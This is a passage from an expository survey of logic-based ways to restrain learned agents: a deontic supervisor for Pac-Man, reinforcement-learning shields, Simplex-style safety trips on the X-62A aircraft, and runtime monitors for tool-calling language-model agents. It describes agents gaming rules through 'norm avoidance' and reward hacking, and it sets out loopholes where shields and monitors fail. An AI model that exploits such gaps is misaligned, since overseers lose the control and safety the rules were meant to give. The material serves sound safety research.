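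The main rule in the experiments is that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. Earlier researchers introduced this "vegan" version of the game and trained an agent to follow the rule. It makes a reasonable small test because eating ghosts increases the agent's reward.

### Rules that can give way

Defeasible deontic logic derives conclusions from facts and rules, and allows one rule to override another. A *strict* rule, such as "every sparrow is a bird", has no exceptions. A *defeasible* rule, such as "birds fly", holds unless there is evidence against it. A *defeater* can stop the prover from concluding that a penguin flies, but it can't establish that the penguin doesn't fly. A priority ordering determines which rule prevails when rules conflict.

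The prover, SPINdle, can prove a conclusion only if a rule supports it and that rule's conditions hold. Every rule for the opposite conclusion must either have an unmet condition or be overridden by a stronger rule. If two equally strong rules conflict, neither conclusion follows, so conflicting duties don't make everything provable, whereas in standard deontic logic they do. The logic can also express contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another duty is violated, as in Chisholm's puzzle.

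### One move, from game state to permitted actions

The agent has five actions: North, South, East, West and Stop. "Eat a ghost" is not among them, so the programmers had to write rules that connect it to the five. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, a longer account of the same system, give the rules for a position in which Pac-Man is at column 2, row 3, and a ghost is two cells to the north. If the ghost is scared, the decision runs as follows:

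1. A translator turns the game state into facts: Pac-Man is at (2,3), the ghost is at (2,5), and the ghost is scared.
2. A strict rule, generated for this position, states that the ghost is in range to the north. If Pac-Man moved to (2,4), the ghost could step into the same cell.
3. The rule against eating ghosts has no conditions and no opposing rule, so the prover concludes that Pac-Man ought not to eat the ghost.
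4. Another rule states that if a scared ghost is in range to the north and Pac-Man ought not to eat it, he ought not to go north. Its conditions hold, so the prover forbids North.
5. The supervisor deletes North from the list of possible actions. The policy picks the remaining action with the highest estimated reward.

The ghost might have moved away, in which case going north would have been harmless. The rules are deliberately cautious and treat any move that could end in eating a ghost as if it would.

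If scared ghosts close in from both ends of a corridor, the prover may forbid every available action. The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil. For each action, it adds the assumption that Pac-Man ought to take it, reruns the prover, and uses the log to compute a score, which is the number of rules that applied minus the number that were defeated. The supervisor passes the highest-scoring actions to the policy, which breaks any tie, so in the corridor the policy usually determines which ghost Pac-Man eats. The supervisor also saves a report of the position.

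This score weights every rule equally, so an agent forced to choose between one grave violation and two trivial ones would commit the grave one.

### Ghosts eaten with and without the supervisor

Neufeld and colleagues tested two policies. The "safe" policy came from training that did not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones, so the agent learned to avoid both. The agent with the "hungry" policy had learned to hunt scared ghosts for points. A "vegetarian" rule, which protects only the blue ghost, gave the hungry agent more freedom. The 2021 tests used batches of 100 games, and the 2022 tests used 1,000 games and agents with more training.

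| Policy and rules | Won, 100 games | Average score | Blue / orange ghosts per game | Won, 1,000 games | Average score | Blue / orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, no supervisor | 88% | 1,189 | 0.02 / 0.03 | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.007 / 0.06 |
| Safe, vegan | 89% | 1,193 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.005 / 0.015 |
| Hungry, no supervisor | 87% | 1,504 | 0.89 / 0.81 | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
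| Hungry, vegan | 92% | 1,212 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 / 0.02 |
| Hungry, vegetarian | 94% | 1,414 | 0.01 / 0.79 | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.00 / 0.79 |
| Hungry, vegetarian, with "danger" rule | 87% | 1,336 | 0.00 / 0.88 | 90.1% | 1,361 | 0.00 / 0.81 |

The supervisor's effect on the hungry agent is far too large to be chance. In the longer test, the agent ate about 1,740 ghosts without the supervisor and 43 with it. Its score fell because it collected far fewer points for ghosts, but it won about as many games. The supervised agent ate no ghosts in the earlier 100-game batch. At the rate seen in the longer test, it would have eaten about four, so the earlier result was probably due in part to luck or to the agent's different training.

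According to the saved reports, nearly all the remaining violations occurred when scared ghosts had trapped Pac-Man from two sides, and once in 2,000 games a ghost had trapped him in a dead end. Neufeld and colleagues proved that these are the only positions in which the vegan agent has no compliant action. They argue that two ghosts cannot block three or more open directions. The argument depends on each ghost blocking only one direction at a time, which is true if the corridors are one cell wide.

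The vegetarian agent could also eat a blue ghost without breaking the rules as encoded in the prover. This happened when Pac-Man and the ghost entered a power pellet's cell at the same moment. The game marks the ghost as scared after Pac-Man moves but before it determines who eats whom. The ghost was not yet scared when the prover checked the move, so the rule against eating it did not exclude the move. Every inference was correct, but the rules did not account for this order of events.

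In response, Neufeld and colleagues added a rule that keeps Pac-Man away from four dangerous spots in the maze when a ghost is near. The number of blue ghosts eaten fell from one in 100 games to none. That is very little evidence that the rule works, especially since the better-trained agent of 2022 ate no blue ghosts in 1,000 games without it. The reports were still useful, because they let the programmers find a gap in the rules and close it without retraining the agent.

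Neufeld and colleagues tested a stricter rule that barred the vegan agent from the power pellets, so that ghosts would never become scared. The agent ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games. Pac-Man can win without the power pellets, but the policy had not learned about the rule and kept giving its highest estimate to moves that the supervisor then removed. The next best action was sometimes to stand still, and Pac-Man could remain stuck until a ghost caught him.

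### How much the linear-time result mattered

The prover has to finish before every move. Logicians had shown that it can compute all the conclusions of a set of facts and rules in time proportional to the size of the set. This result, decidability with a time limit, helped make the supervisor practical. The set rarely contained more than 50 rules, and the prover, SPINdle, took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 at most. Finding the lesser evil took 45.6 milliseconds on average. Rao and Georgeff had rejected a theorem prover at the core of their agents because they could not limit how long it would reason. Reasoning in the supervisor's logic has such a limit, and Neufeld and colleagues gave computational feasibility as a reason for choosing that logic.

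A later experiment suggests that the game did not need a linear-time guarantee. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) replaced SPINdle with answer set programming, a general technique in which a solver searches for the combinations of statements that best satisfy a list of constraints. Its worst case is much harder, since even deciding whether a simple program has a solution is NP-complete. Yet the new supervisor ran in 6.7 seconds on average, compared with 10.1 for the old one, and the vegan agent ate 31 ghosts in 1,000 games instead of 43. The difference in ghosts could be chance, but the running times show that worst-case complexity matters little when the problem is this small. The linear-time bound would matter more with thousands of rules.

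Hatschka and colleagues also state a kind of soundness and completeness result for the core of their program, namely that its first nine rules generate all the consistent combinations of duties and actions and no others. The working program adds constraints that discard unnecessary duties. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that the program is no longer complete with these constraints, and the supervisor works because it discards the worse combinations.

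The original supervisor also has a compliance theorem, which guarantees that its filter returns either an empty list or a list of actions that violate no rule. The proof is short because the filter deletes any action the prover forbids. The theorem gives no assurance about positions where the list is empty, and those positions account for nearly all the ghosts that the vegan agent ate. It also covers only the rules as written, so it did not rule out the accident at the power pellet.

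### Why a temporal formula cannot be an obligation

*On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) proves that no LTL operator can represent an obligation directly. This makes it harder to enforce duties with LTL's well-developed tools for constraining learning agents, including shields, which engineers compute before the agent starts.

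Suppose there were a formula O(p, q), meaning "p is obligatory when q", that was true of exactly the runs that comply with the obligation. The proof derives a contradiction:

1. Take an obligation that some run complies with. That run satisfies O(p, q).
2. The negation, ¬O(p, q), should mean that p is not obligatory when q. This is a permission to do otherwise.
3. No run can violate a permission, so the same run complies with this one too. It should therefore satisfy ¬O(p, q).
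4. No run satisfies both a formula and its negation, so the supposed operator cannot exist.

The proof doesn't use "always", "next" or "until", so it would also apply to any other logic that evaluates single runs and treats negation in the ordinary way. Its point is that complying with a norm differs from making a statement true. An engineer may not need an operator that expresses this difference, because describing the compliant runs is often sufficient.

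The LTL formula G(q → p) is true of exactly the runs in which p holds whenever q does, even though it does not mean that p is obligatory. An engineer can build exceptions into q. For larger sets of norms, Neufeld and colleagues automated the translation into LTL. Their algorithm goes through every combination of state labels, uses the deontic prover to check whether that combination involves an unfulfilled duty, and if so writes a formula requiring the agent never to enter such a state. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of labels, but the algorithm has to run only once, before training.

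Duties triggered by violations are harder to handle. In a second game, a merchant crosses a forest to a market, gathering wood and ore on the way. Bandits attack in some areas. A "pacifist" merchant ought to stay out of dangerous areas, but if attacked in one, ought to negotiate by handing over the goods. The only way out of the merchant's home area goes through a dangerous area.

If the LTL formula demands full compliance, it reduces to "never be in danger", so the second duty adds nothing and the merchant can never leave home. If the formula accepts any run in which the merchant makes up for each violation by negotiating, the first duty adds nothing, and the most profitable compliant route goes through both dangerous areas, including one the merchant could have avoided. Under the deontic supervisor, the merchant behaved as intended, crossing the first area, giving up the goods, and going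 around the second. The comparison is somewhat indirect, because Neufeld and colleagues worked out the LTL routes by hand instead of running them through a shield.

### Training the agent to follow the norms

The supervisor looks only one move ahead. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) illustrates the problem with a self-driving car whose planned route leads down a one-way street to a private road. There, the supervisor can only choose between trespassing and reversing illegally. A car that had taken the rules into account while planning would have taken another route.

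In *norm-guided* reinforcement learning, the prover therefore assesses actions during training. The agent learns two sets of estimates, one for its ordinary reward and one for future violations, and prioritises avoiding violations. An earlier theorem showed that this priority makes the size of the penalty irrelevant. But the first version penalised an action equally whether it broke one rule or several, so a merchant forced into danger fought the bandits instead of negotiating. Neufeld corrected this by counting violations. On a map with four dangerous areas, the new agent entered one it could have avoided, because the alternative led through two others.

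The same paper reports a fault in the original supervisor, which recognised a violation only if it could prove that a particular action was forbidden. Suppose the merchant ought to negotiate, and both handing over goods and singing count as negotiating. The old translation made both actions obligatory, and because the agent can do only one thing at a time, each obligation ruled out the other action. Under the corrected definition, a violation occurs when the prover can derive a duty but cannot derive that the agent fulfils it, so either action is acceptable. The compliance theorem was correct, but it relied on a definition of violation that did not fit some ordinary rules.

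Neufeld also avoided calling the prover at each step. Since the number of violations depends only on the labels and the action, a program can compute it for every combination in advance and store the results in a table. This took 484 milliseconds for the merchant and then cut training time by about 99.5%. The prover's speed no longer affects the agent's moves, but the table grows exponentially with the number of labels in the rules.

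In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan replaced the deontic prover with a *restraining bolt*, which rewards an agent for satisfying temporal formulas. This goes wrong with conditional duties. "If at a tree, do not cut it" is true at every step away from a tree, so an agent can keep earning the reward by doing nothing useful. In one small example, no reward works, because it would have to exceed 103.1 points per step to keep a merchant from cutting the tree but stay below 60.0 to keep the merchant from lingering among the bandits.

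Neufeld and colleagues solved this by penalising violations instead, with a separate penalty for each rule. The pacifist merchant loses 5 points for being in a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over the goods when attacked, and it learns the intended behaviour. The separate penalties keep the two duties distinct, which a single LTL formula had failed to do. But they were found by trial and error, and the agent weighs them against its other rewards, so breaking a rule would still be worthwhile if the reward were large enough.

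### Learning to escape a norm's conditions

Exceptions to a rule give a learning agent another way to pursue its reward. In one variant of the 2022 Pac-Man tests, an agent that had eaten one ghost was allowed to eat more for the rest of the game. Over 1,000 games, it broke the rule 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the extra rewards led the agent into more positions where it could not avoid eating a ghost. The increase from 43 violations to 55 is small enough to be chance, but the explanation is plausible because the supervisor blocked forbidden moves without removing the reward for reaching a position where every move was forbidden.

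Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls the general problem *norm avoidance* and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in ways its designer did not intend. Norm avoidance could arise in another version of the merchant game, where the merchant is allowed to cut down a tree only when carrying no wood. A merchant who dropped the wood before reaching each tree could cut down the whole forest without violating the rule, and a prover would correctly find every step permissible.

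It can be hard to tell when norm avoidance is cheating, because agents also have legitimate reasons to change their circumstances. Alcaraz proposes ways to discourage it and distinguishes cases by whether the agent or something else made the norm inapplicable, whether the agent could have reached its goal while fully complying, and whether it had a second goal that required passing through the state that cancels the norm. These distinctions all depend on the agent's alternatives, so checking whether the current action is permitted is not enough to make them.

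### From the maze to a working system

The Pac-Man supervisor enforced rules on a learned system by blocking moves the policy would otherwise have made, but the system was not deployed. The prover received the exact positions of Pac-Man and both ghosts, along with whether the ghosts were scared, and had at most five actions to assess. A hospital robot would have to estimate such facts from its sensors, which could mislead it as the dirty camera misled the delivery robot. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on accurate estimates, and expect it to scale poorly to applications that must process large amounts of data very quickly. In 2024, they still listed driving simulators among the more complex environments they hoped to try.

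## Shields for reinforcement learning and backup controllers on aircraft

The Pac-Man supervisor looked only one move ahead, so it could let the agent walk into a corridor where every move broke a rule. A shield keeps the agent out of such traps. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed how to compute a shield from a safety formula and a model of the environment before a learning agent takes its first action. They compare the problem to driving towards a cliff, where the car has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

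### Computing a shield for a water tank

Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent learns when to open and close the inlet valve so that the heater uses as little energy as possible. It must not let the tank overflow or run dry, and to limit wear it must keep each valve setting for at least three seconds. In LTL, with one step per second, the rules are

G(*level* > 0) ∧ G(*level* < 100) ∧ G((*open* ∧ X*close*) → (XX*close* ∧ XXX*close*)) ∧ G((*close* ∧ X*open*) → (XX*open* ∧ XXX*open*))

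The computation has four steps:

1. An algorithm translates the formula into an *automaton*, a finite machine that reads the run second by second and enters an error state as soon as the run breaks a rule. For the wear rule, it only has to track how long the valve has kept its present setting. Every safety property that LTL can express has such an automaton.
2. An engineer supplies a second automaton, the *abstraction*, which describes what the tank can do. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open and none when it is closed, while between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The abstraction leaves out the heater, because energy use has no bearing on the rules.
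3. A program combines the two automata into a game. In each round the environment picks any water level that the abstraction permits, and the agent picks a valve setting. The agent loses if the run ever breaks a rule. For the tank, the game has 602 states.
4. The program solves the game by working backwards from the lost states.

The last step can be worked out by hand in whole litres. A level of 100 is lost. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, 98 and 99 are lost too, because 2 litres may flow in while nothing flows out. With two more seconds, every level from 96 up is lost, and with three, every level from 94 up. The agent may therefore open the valve at 93, from which the level can reach at most 99, but not at 94. Closing the valve for three seconds can drain 3 litres, so the agent may close it only at 4 litres or more.

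The states that remain form the *winning region*. From any of them, the agent can obey the rules forever, whatever the tank does within the limits of the abstraction. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to a state in this region. In their review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note that the backward search takes time proportional to the size of the game. The tank's shield took less than a second to compute.

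### Before or after the agent chooses

Suppose the water level is 95, the valve has been closed for ten seconds, and the agent's estimates favour opening it. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of safe actions, which here contains only "close". A *post-shield* lets the agent choose "open" but sends "close" to the valve. Both have the same effect on the water level, but they place different requirements on the learning algorithm.

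A pre-shield needs an algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, as versions of several common algorithms do. A post-shield works with any agent, including one already trained without a shield.

When a post-shield replaces an unsafe action, the trainer must decide what the agent should learn from the action it proposed but did not take. For a shield that replaces "open" with "close", Alshiekh and colleagues considered either penalising "open" or giving it the reward that "close" earned. A penalty does not guarantee that the agent stops proposing unsafe actions, and the agent has no reason to stop if they earn the replacement's reward, so the shield must stay in place after training in both cases. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action the shield chose.

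An agent can also give the shield a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. This helped in a simulated grid world with a moving opponent, where only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four kinds of simulation: grid worlds, a car driving around a block, the Atari game *Seaquest* and the tank. The unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In *Seaquest*, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without lowering the agent's score. The agent saw only the screen image, but the shield, like the Pac-Man supervisor, took its facts directly from the game.

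### What the theorem covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct and interfere minimally. Correctness means that, as long as the environment never does anything the abstraction excludes, every run obeys the formula and the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction and the observations so far could then cause a violation, however the agent behaved afterwards.

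Neither result assumes anything about how the agent learns or how well. This makes shields attractive for neural networks, whose inner workings are hard to analyse, but the guarantee then depends heavily on the abstraction.

Suppose the water pressure rises so that 3 litres per second flow through the open valve. The agent opens it at 93 litres, as the shield permits. If nothing flows out, the level is 96 after one second, 99 after two and 102 after three, so the tank overflows. Closing the valve early would prevent the overflow but break the three-second rule, so the run violates the formula either way. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover a tank that fills this fast.

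If the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, the construction counts the game as won and every later action as safe, because the agent only has to succeed in environments that fit the model. A shield that followed this rule literally would stop restricting the agent at 96 litres, the first reading that contradicts the model. An engineer could use the same reading to trigger an alarm, since it proves the model wrong.

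The engineer could also have planned for higher pressure. If the abstraction allowed up to 3 litres per second, the highest level at which the agent may open the valve would fall only from 93 to 90. But if the abstraction allows for a blocked pipe, so that an open valve may deliver no water, the tank can drain whatever the agent does. The winning region is then empty and no shield exists. This holds however rare blocked pipes are, because the game treats everything possible as if an opponent might choose it.

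### Shields that accept some risk

Probabilistic shields respond to this problem by using a Markov decision process as the model, in which each action leads to the possible next states with given probabilities. Könighofer and colleagues point out that assuming sensors never fail is too optimistic, while assuming they always fail is too pessimistic. A common rule permits an action if the agent could still keep the probability of disaster within a limit by acting as safely as possible afterwards. The rule usually covers a fixed number of steps, because anything with a constant chance of happening at each step will almost certainly happen eventually.

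This rule has a loophole, which the review illustrates with a four-step task. At each step, action A is harmless and action B has a 10% chance of leading to disaster. The limit for the whole task is also 10%, so an agent may take B once. But the shield counts only the risk from the current step onwards. Taking B now and A afterwards carries a risk of 10%, so the shield permits B at every step. An agent that takes B all four times meets disaster with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

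No rule can close such loopholes without some cost. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that once the limit lies strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield is both safe for every agent and harmless to every agent that was already safe. Their proof needs only five states. Retold with a coin and a limit of 50%, it runs as follows:

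1. A fair coin sends the agent to room 1 or room 2. Each room has a safe exit and a fatal one.
2. An agent that would take the fatal exit only in room 1 dies with a probability of 50%, so it meets the limit. So does an agent that would take it only in room 2.
3. An agent that would take the fatal exit in either room is certain to die.
4. The shield can observe only the room that the agent is in. If it permits the fatal exit in both rooms, it fails to stop the third agent. If it blocks the exit in room 1 or room 2, it interferes with an agent that met the limit.

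If the limit is zero, the conflict disappears, because a single path is enough to show that an action is unsafe. The classical shield is then both safe and minimally restrictive.

Heck and colleagues also designed shields that are always safe and as permissive as safety allows. One of them learns during use. It blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, then calculates whether permitting that choice would keep the worst case within the limit. If so, it permits the choice from the next episode on. In the coin example, the shield would come to permit the fatal exit only in the room that came up first. Updating mid-episode would be quicker, but Heck and colleagues prove that it can allow unsafe behaviour.

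The experiments compared shields on four simulated models (a slippery corridor, two drone deliveries and a power-management task), with three agents and three risk limits for each, or 36 combinations in total. With a common shield, which tolerates a fixed increase in risk at each step, the risk exceeded the limit in 12 of them. In the power-management task, an agent that ignored safety reached a bad state with a probability of 47.9%, with or without this shield. The new shield kept the risk to the 1.0% limit. In the corridor, with a limit of 10%, the classical shield permitted only 2.0% of the agent's choices, while the new one permitted 20.4%.

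These guarantees assume that the shield has the exact probabilities. A drone's designer might estimate the chance of a gust at 5% when it is really 8%, and the bound on the risk would then fail just as the tank's limit did.

In *SC2*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli extend shields to a logic in which one probabilistic requirement can contain another, such as "with 99% probability, stay where a second safety condition holds with 90% probability". They prove that their method ensures that an agent meets such requirements both during and after training.

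### A shield for continuous movement

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so a list of states like the tank's would be either enormous or too crude. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) uses an extension of LTL that can compare real numbers.

Before using a set of rules, designers need to know that it is *realizable*, meaning that in every situation the robot might face, some action satisfies all the rules. This is a stronger requirement than consistency. The rules "turn left if something is on the right" and "turn right if something is on the left" are consistent, but a robot with obstacles on both sides cannot follow both.

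In the full language, formulas can refer back to earlier values without limit, and a program that checks realizability may never finish. Kim and colleagues identified a decidable fragment, which covers rules where the current situation and the chosen action determine the relevant next values, and rewrote their rules to fit it. A decidability result thus shaped the rules that governed a learned agent. That result concerned realizability, whereas the results for agent logics usually concern validity.

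The agent steered a simulated robot through unfamiliar surroundings to a target. The robot's lidar measured the distance to obstacles in a fixed set of directions. One set of rules used these distances to limit how far the robot could turn or move. Another stopped it from repeating an action in the same place within a certain time, since a robot that only avoids collisions may rock back and forth forever. In the full version, the shield replaced an unsafe action with the closest safe one.

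Kim and colleagues tested two fully trained agents, two partly trained ones, and an "unsafe" one, which was a fully trained agent without its lidar readings. Each agent made 100 runs with each of five random seeds. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the target and the percentage that ended in a collision.

| Agent | No shield | Collision rules only | Full shield |
|---|---|---|---|
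| Expert A | 87 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 92 / 0 |
| Expert B | 88 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| Moderate A | 77 / 1 | 76 / 0 | 80 / 0 |
| Moderate B | 85 / 4 | 85 / 0 | 87 / 0 |
| Unsafe | 22 / 78 | 40 / 0 | 69 / 1 |

The blinded agent is the most informative case because the shield was responsible for nearly all of its safety. Without a shield, it collided in 78% of its runs. The few collisions that remained with the shield happened because the lidar did not register some obstacles, so the shield applied its rules correctly to incomplete readings. Kim and colleagues say that more lidar beams would prevent these collisions.

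The realizability check also revealed a fault that testing had missed. With one setting of the rule against repetition, the shield found a safe action at every step of 500 test episodes, but the check showed that this setting leaves no safe action in some situations.

Kim and colleagues' shield cannot yet guarantee a replacement action in real time, which they list as an obstacle to using the method on a physical robot.

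### What stands between shields and real use

Könighofer and colleagues list dependence on a model as the first drawback of shields. A shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. Model size is another problem. Current methods can handle models with billions of states, partly by leaving out features that do not affect safety, such as the drone's destination, but real applications may need far larger models.

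Computing the best behaviour becomes hard or even undecidable when the shield has only partial information about the current state. Cautious shields are still possible, because a shield may forbid some safe actions as long as it permits no unsafe ones. Most verification problems are undecidable when there are several agents, each with its own shield.

A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, such as a drone arriving at its destination. A shield can stop the drone from draining its battery on the way. But if the drone is merely slow, there is no particular moment when the shield should step in, because the drone might still arrive without help.

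A shield can also make learning worse, since an agent that never enters dangerous states may generalise less well. In the review's own demonstration, a simulated drone had to deliver a package among buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind would push it sideways. Shields that accepted a risk of 3% or 5% over 20 steps led to faster learning and higher rewards than no shield. A shield that accepted no risk forced the drone to fly all the way around a building, and its final reward was lower.

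All the experiments described so far took place in simulation. The review reports that researchers first applied shields to computer games and have only recently taken "first steps" in robotics and autonomous driving. It includes no case in which a shield synthesized from a logical formula restrained a learned system in everyday use. This is only modest evidence that there are none, because a survey of methods could easily miss an industrial use. The Air Force has let learned controllers fly a real fighter aircraft, but with a much older kind of protection.

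### Letting a trusted controller take over

In aviation, *runtime assurance* means that a monitor can take control away from a component that nobody has fully verified. The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple backup controller that engineers understand thoroughly, and a switch. The complex controller flies until the aircraft nears a state from which the backup could no longer recover, and then the switch hands control to the backup.

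Suppose an aircraft must stay above 10,000 feet and is descending at 500 feet per second. If the backup controller slows the descent at a steady rate and levels off in four seconds, the aircraft loses 1,000 feet, so the controller has to take over at 11,000 feet or higher. If the monitor checks the altitude ten times a second, the aircraft can fall 50 feet between checks, so the threshold for switching to the backup controller must be at least 11,050 feet.

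Heck and colleagues describe shielding as a counterpart to Simplex. The two differ mainly in how they determine which states are safe. A shield's winning region contains every state from which some sequence of actions avoids disaster, whereas Simplex uses only the states from which one particular backup controller can recover. A more skilful manoeuvre might save the aircraft from 10,900 feet, but the switch doesn't account for this, so Simplex steps in earlier than necessary. In return, engineers have to analyse or test only one simple controller, rather than search a game that covers everything an aircraft might do.

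### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that belongs to the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. It can imitate the handling of other aircraft. According to Breaking Defense (2023), an upgrade also gave it a computer system that can run autonomous pilots from different organisations.

The U.S. Air Force's *DOD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* records that AI agents flew the aircraft in 12 tests between 1 and 16 December 2022. In September 2023, an agent flew a mock dogfight against a human-piloted F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, which calls the programme the first use of machine learning in flight-critical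 systems. More recently, agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times over eight flights, according to D'Urso (2026), *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*.

The main protection is a system of "safety trips". According to the aviation news service The Air Current, it monitors more than 200 limits that together define a safe operating envelope. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. This is close to the Simplex arrangement, except that a person takes over after the automatic recovery.

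The test flights have several protections besides the trips. The aircraft's original flight control computer keeps running alongside the experimental software, according to *X-62A completes first successful VSS flight* by Calspan, which makes the simulation system. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, reports that the test teams also had "knock-it-off" criteria for the dogfights, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet. Shield AI is a developer of the agents, and its name is unrelated to shields in the technical sense. The teams also flew defensive manoeuvres before they let the agents attack.

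Engineers validated the trips by flying with them. The system was shown to work in the late 1990s, and by 2022 the school had used the aircraft to test unusual controllers for more than two decades. When the school installed machine-learning models that year, it left the trips unchanged. This was reasonable because a trip responds to what the aircraft is doing, regardless of how the controller works. The correctness theorem for shields also holds regardless of how the learner works, but that is established by proof, while the case for the trips rests on engineering design and flight experience.

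Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the agents were "completely unproven robots" but that every test flight was "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flight in an F-16. He was a safety pilot in the dogfight programme, so he was well placed to judge the risk but not impartial. His judgement does not include a count of how often a trip took control from a learned agent, which would be the most direct evidence that the limits changed what an agent did.

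The trips also affected how the team developed the agents. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said that the team could fly an agent, revise it using the flight data, and fly the new version within hours without running into airworthiness or safety problems. This pace would have been very hard to keep up if every new version had needed its own proof of safety.

Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes Air Force tests in April 2026 of "enhanced safety rules" that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users. InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, attributes the software to 3Laws Robotics. Neither account explains how the software computes its interventions or how it performed, so they do not establish that a shield synthesized from logic has flown.

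The X-62A comes much closer than the Pac-Man agent to being a learned system whose actions are blocked in the real world. But it is still a test aircraft with a pilot on board, and no theorem about a logic is known to have contributed to its safety trips.

### Proofs, engineering and flight tests

In a synthesized shield, logic defines what the rules mean, and an algorithm finds consequences that a designer would overlook, such as the limit of 93 litres. Shield synthesis, like model checking, relies on the truth rules of LTL and a finite model, not on a complete set of axioms. Engineers supply the model and need tests mainly to check whether the real system behaves only in ways the model allows.

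On the X-62A, engineers chose the limits and designed the recovery, and flight tests provided the evidence that it works. Calculations about a model cannot replace testing a real aircraft and its sensors in flight. A DARPA official quoted by ADBR, an Australian defence magazine, said that the first AI flights had no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulations. A shield computed from the same simulator would have contained the same inaccuracies.

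Flight tests, however, cover only the situations flown. The faulty setting in the robot experiment passed 500 episodes, which shows that a gap can survive extensive testing. The X-62A has more than 200 limits, and recovering from one could in principle push the aircraft towards another. A realizability check on a good enough model could search for such conflicts systematically, and engineers could use the flight records to test whether the model is good enough.

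Both approaches also depend on someone specifying the right limits. The trips protect the aircraft's operating envelope. If an agent intercepted the wrong aircraft in a smooth turn at a safe altitude, presumably none of the trips would activate. An engineer could add "never intercept a civilian aircraft" to a shield, but that rule would be only as reliable as the classifier that identified the aircraft.

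## Temporal rules for tool-using language models

A rule about civilian aircraft is hard to enforce because software has to infer an aircraft's identity from sensor data. Agents built on language models are easier to monitor because they act through *tool calls*, structured commands such as "fetch order 123" that a separate program carries out. Each call has an exact name and arguments, so a monitor can record past calls and hold back the next one while it checks a rule. But developers usually lack a model of everything that customers, websites and databases might do, so they cannot compute in advance, as a shield does, which situations lead to a rule being broken. Instead, their monitors mostly compare each proposed call with the calls before it.

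### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program run and halt it. Such a monitor observes a single run, so it cannot enforce a rule that depends on other runs. It cannot know what the program will do next, and the program might stop at any moment, so it must halt any run that is unacceptable so far, even if a later step would have corrected it. It must also catch every bad run after finitely many steps. Schneider proved that any rule enforceable in this way is a safety property.

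His example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in one where everything is allowed, and reading a file moves it to one where sending is forbidden. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor halts the program.

Not every safety property is enforceable. "No user waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it by halting the program, because time keeps passing. Basin et al. (2012) refined the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

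*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can suppress single actions and insert new ones, as well as halt a program. These monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For example, if every refund must eventually be followed by a receipt, the monitor can hold back the refund until the program issues the receipt, and then release both. If the receipt never comes, the refund never takes effect. Holding back actions is less useful with a language model, which often needs the result of one call before it can choose the next.

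Neither kind of monitor can directly enforce "the agent never learns X". Suppose an agent must not learn whether a customer has a medical subscription, and it looks up the customer's delivery day and gets "Thursday". The agent now knows the customer has a medical subscription if only medical orders arrive on Thursdays, but it has learned nothing if all orders do. The log is the same in both cases, so whether the agent learned anything depends on what the lookup would have returned for other customers, just as Bob's knowledge in the authentication protocol depended on other possible runs.

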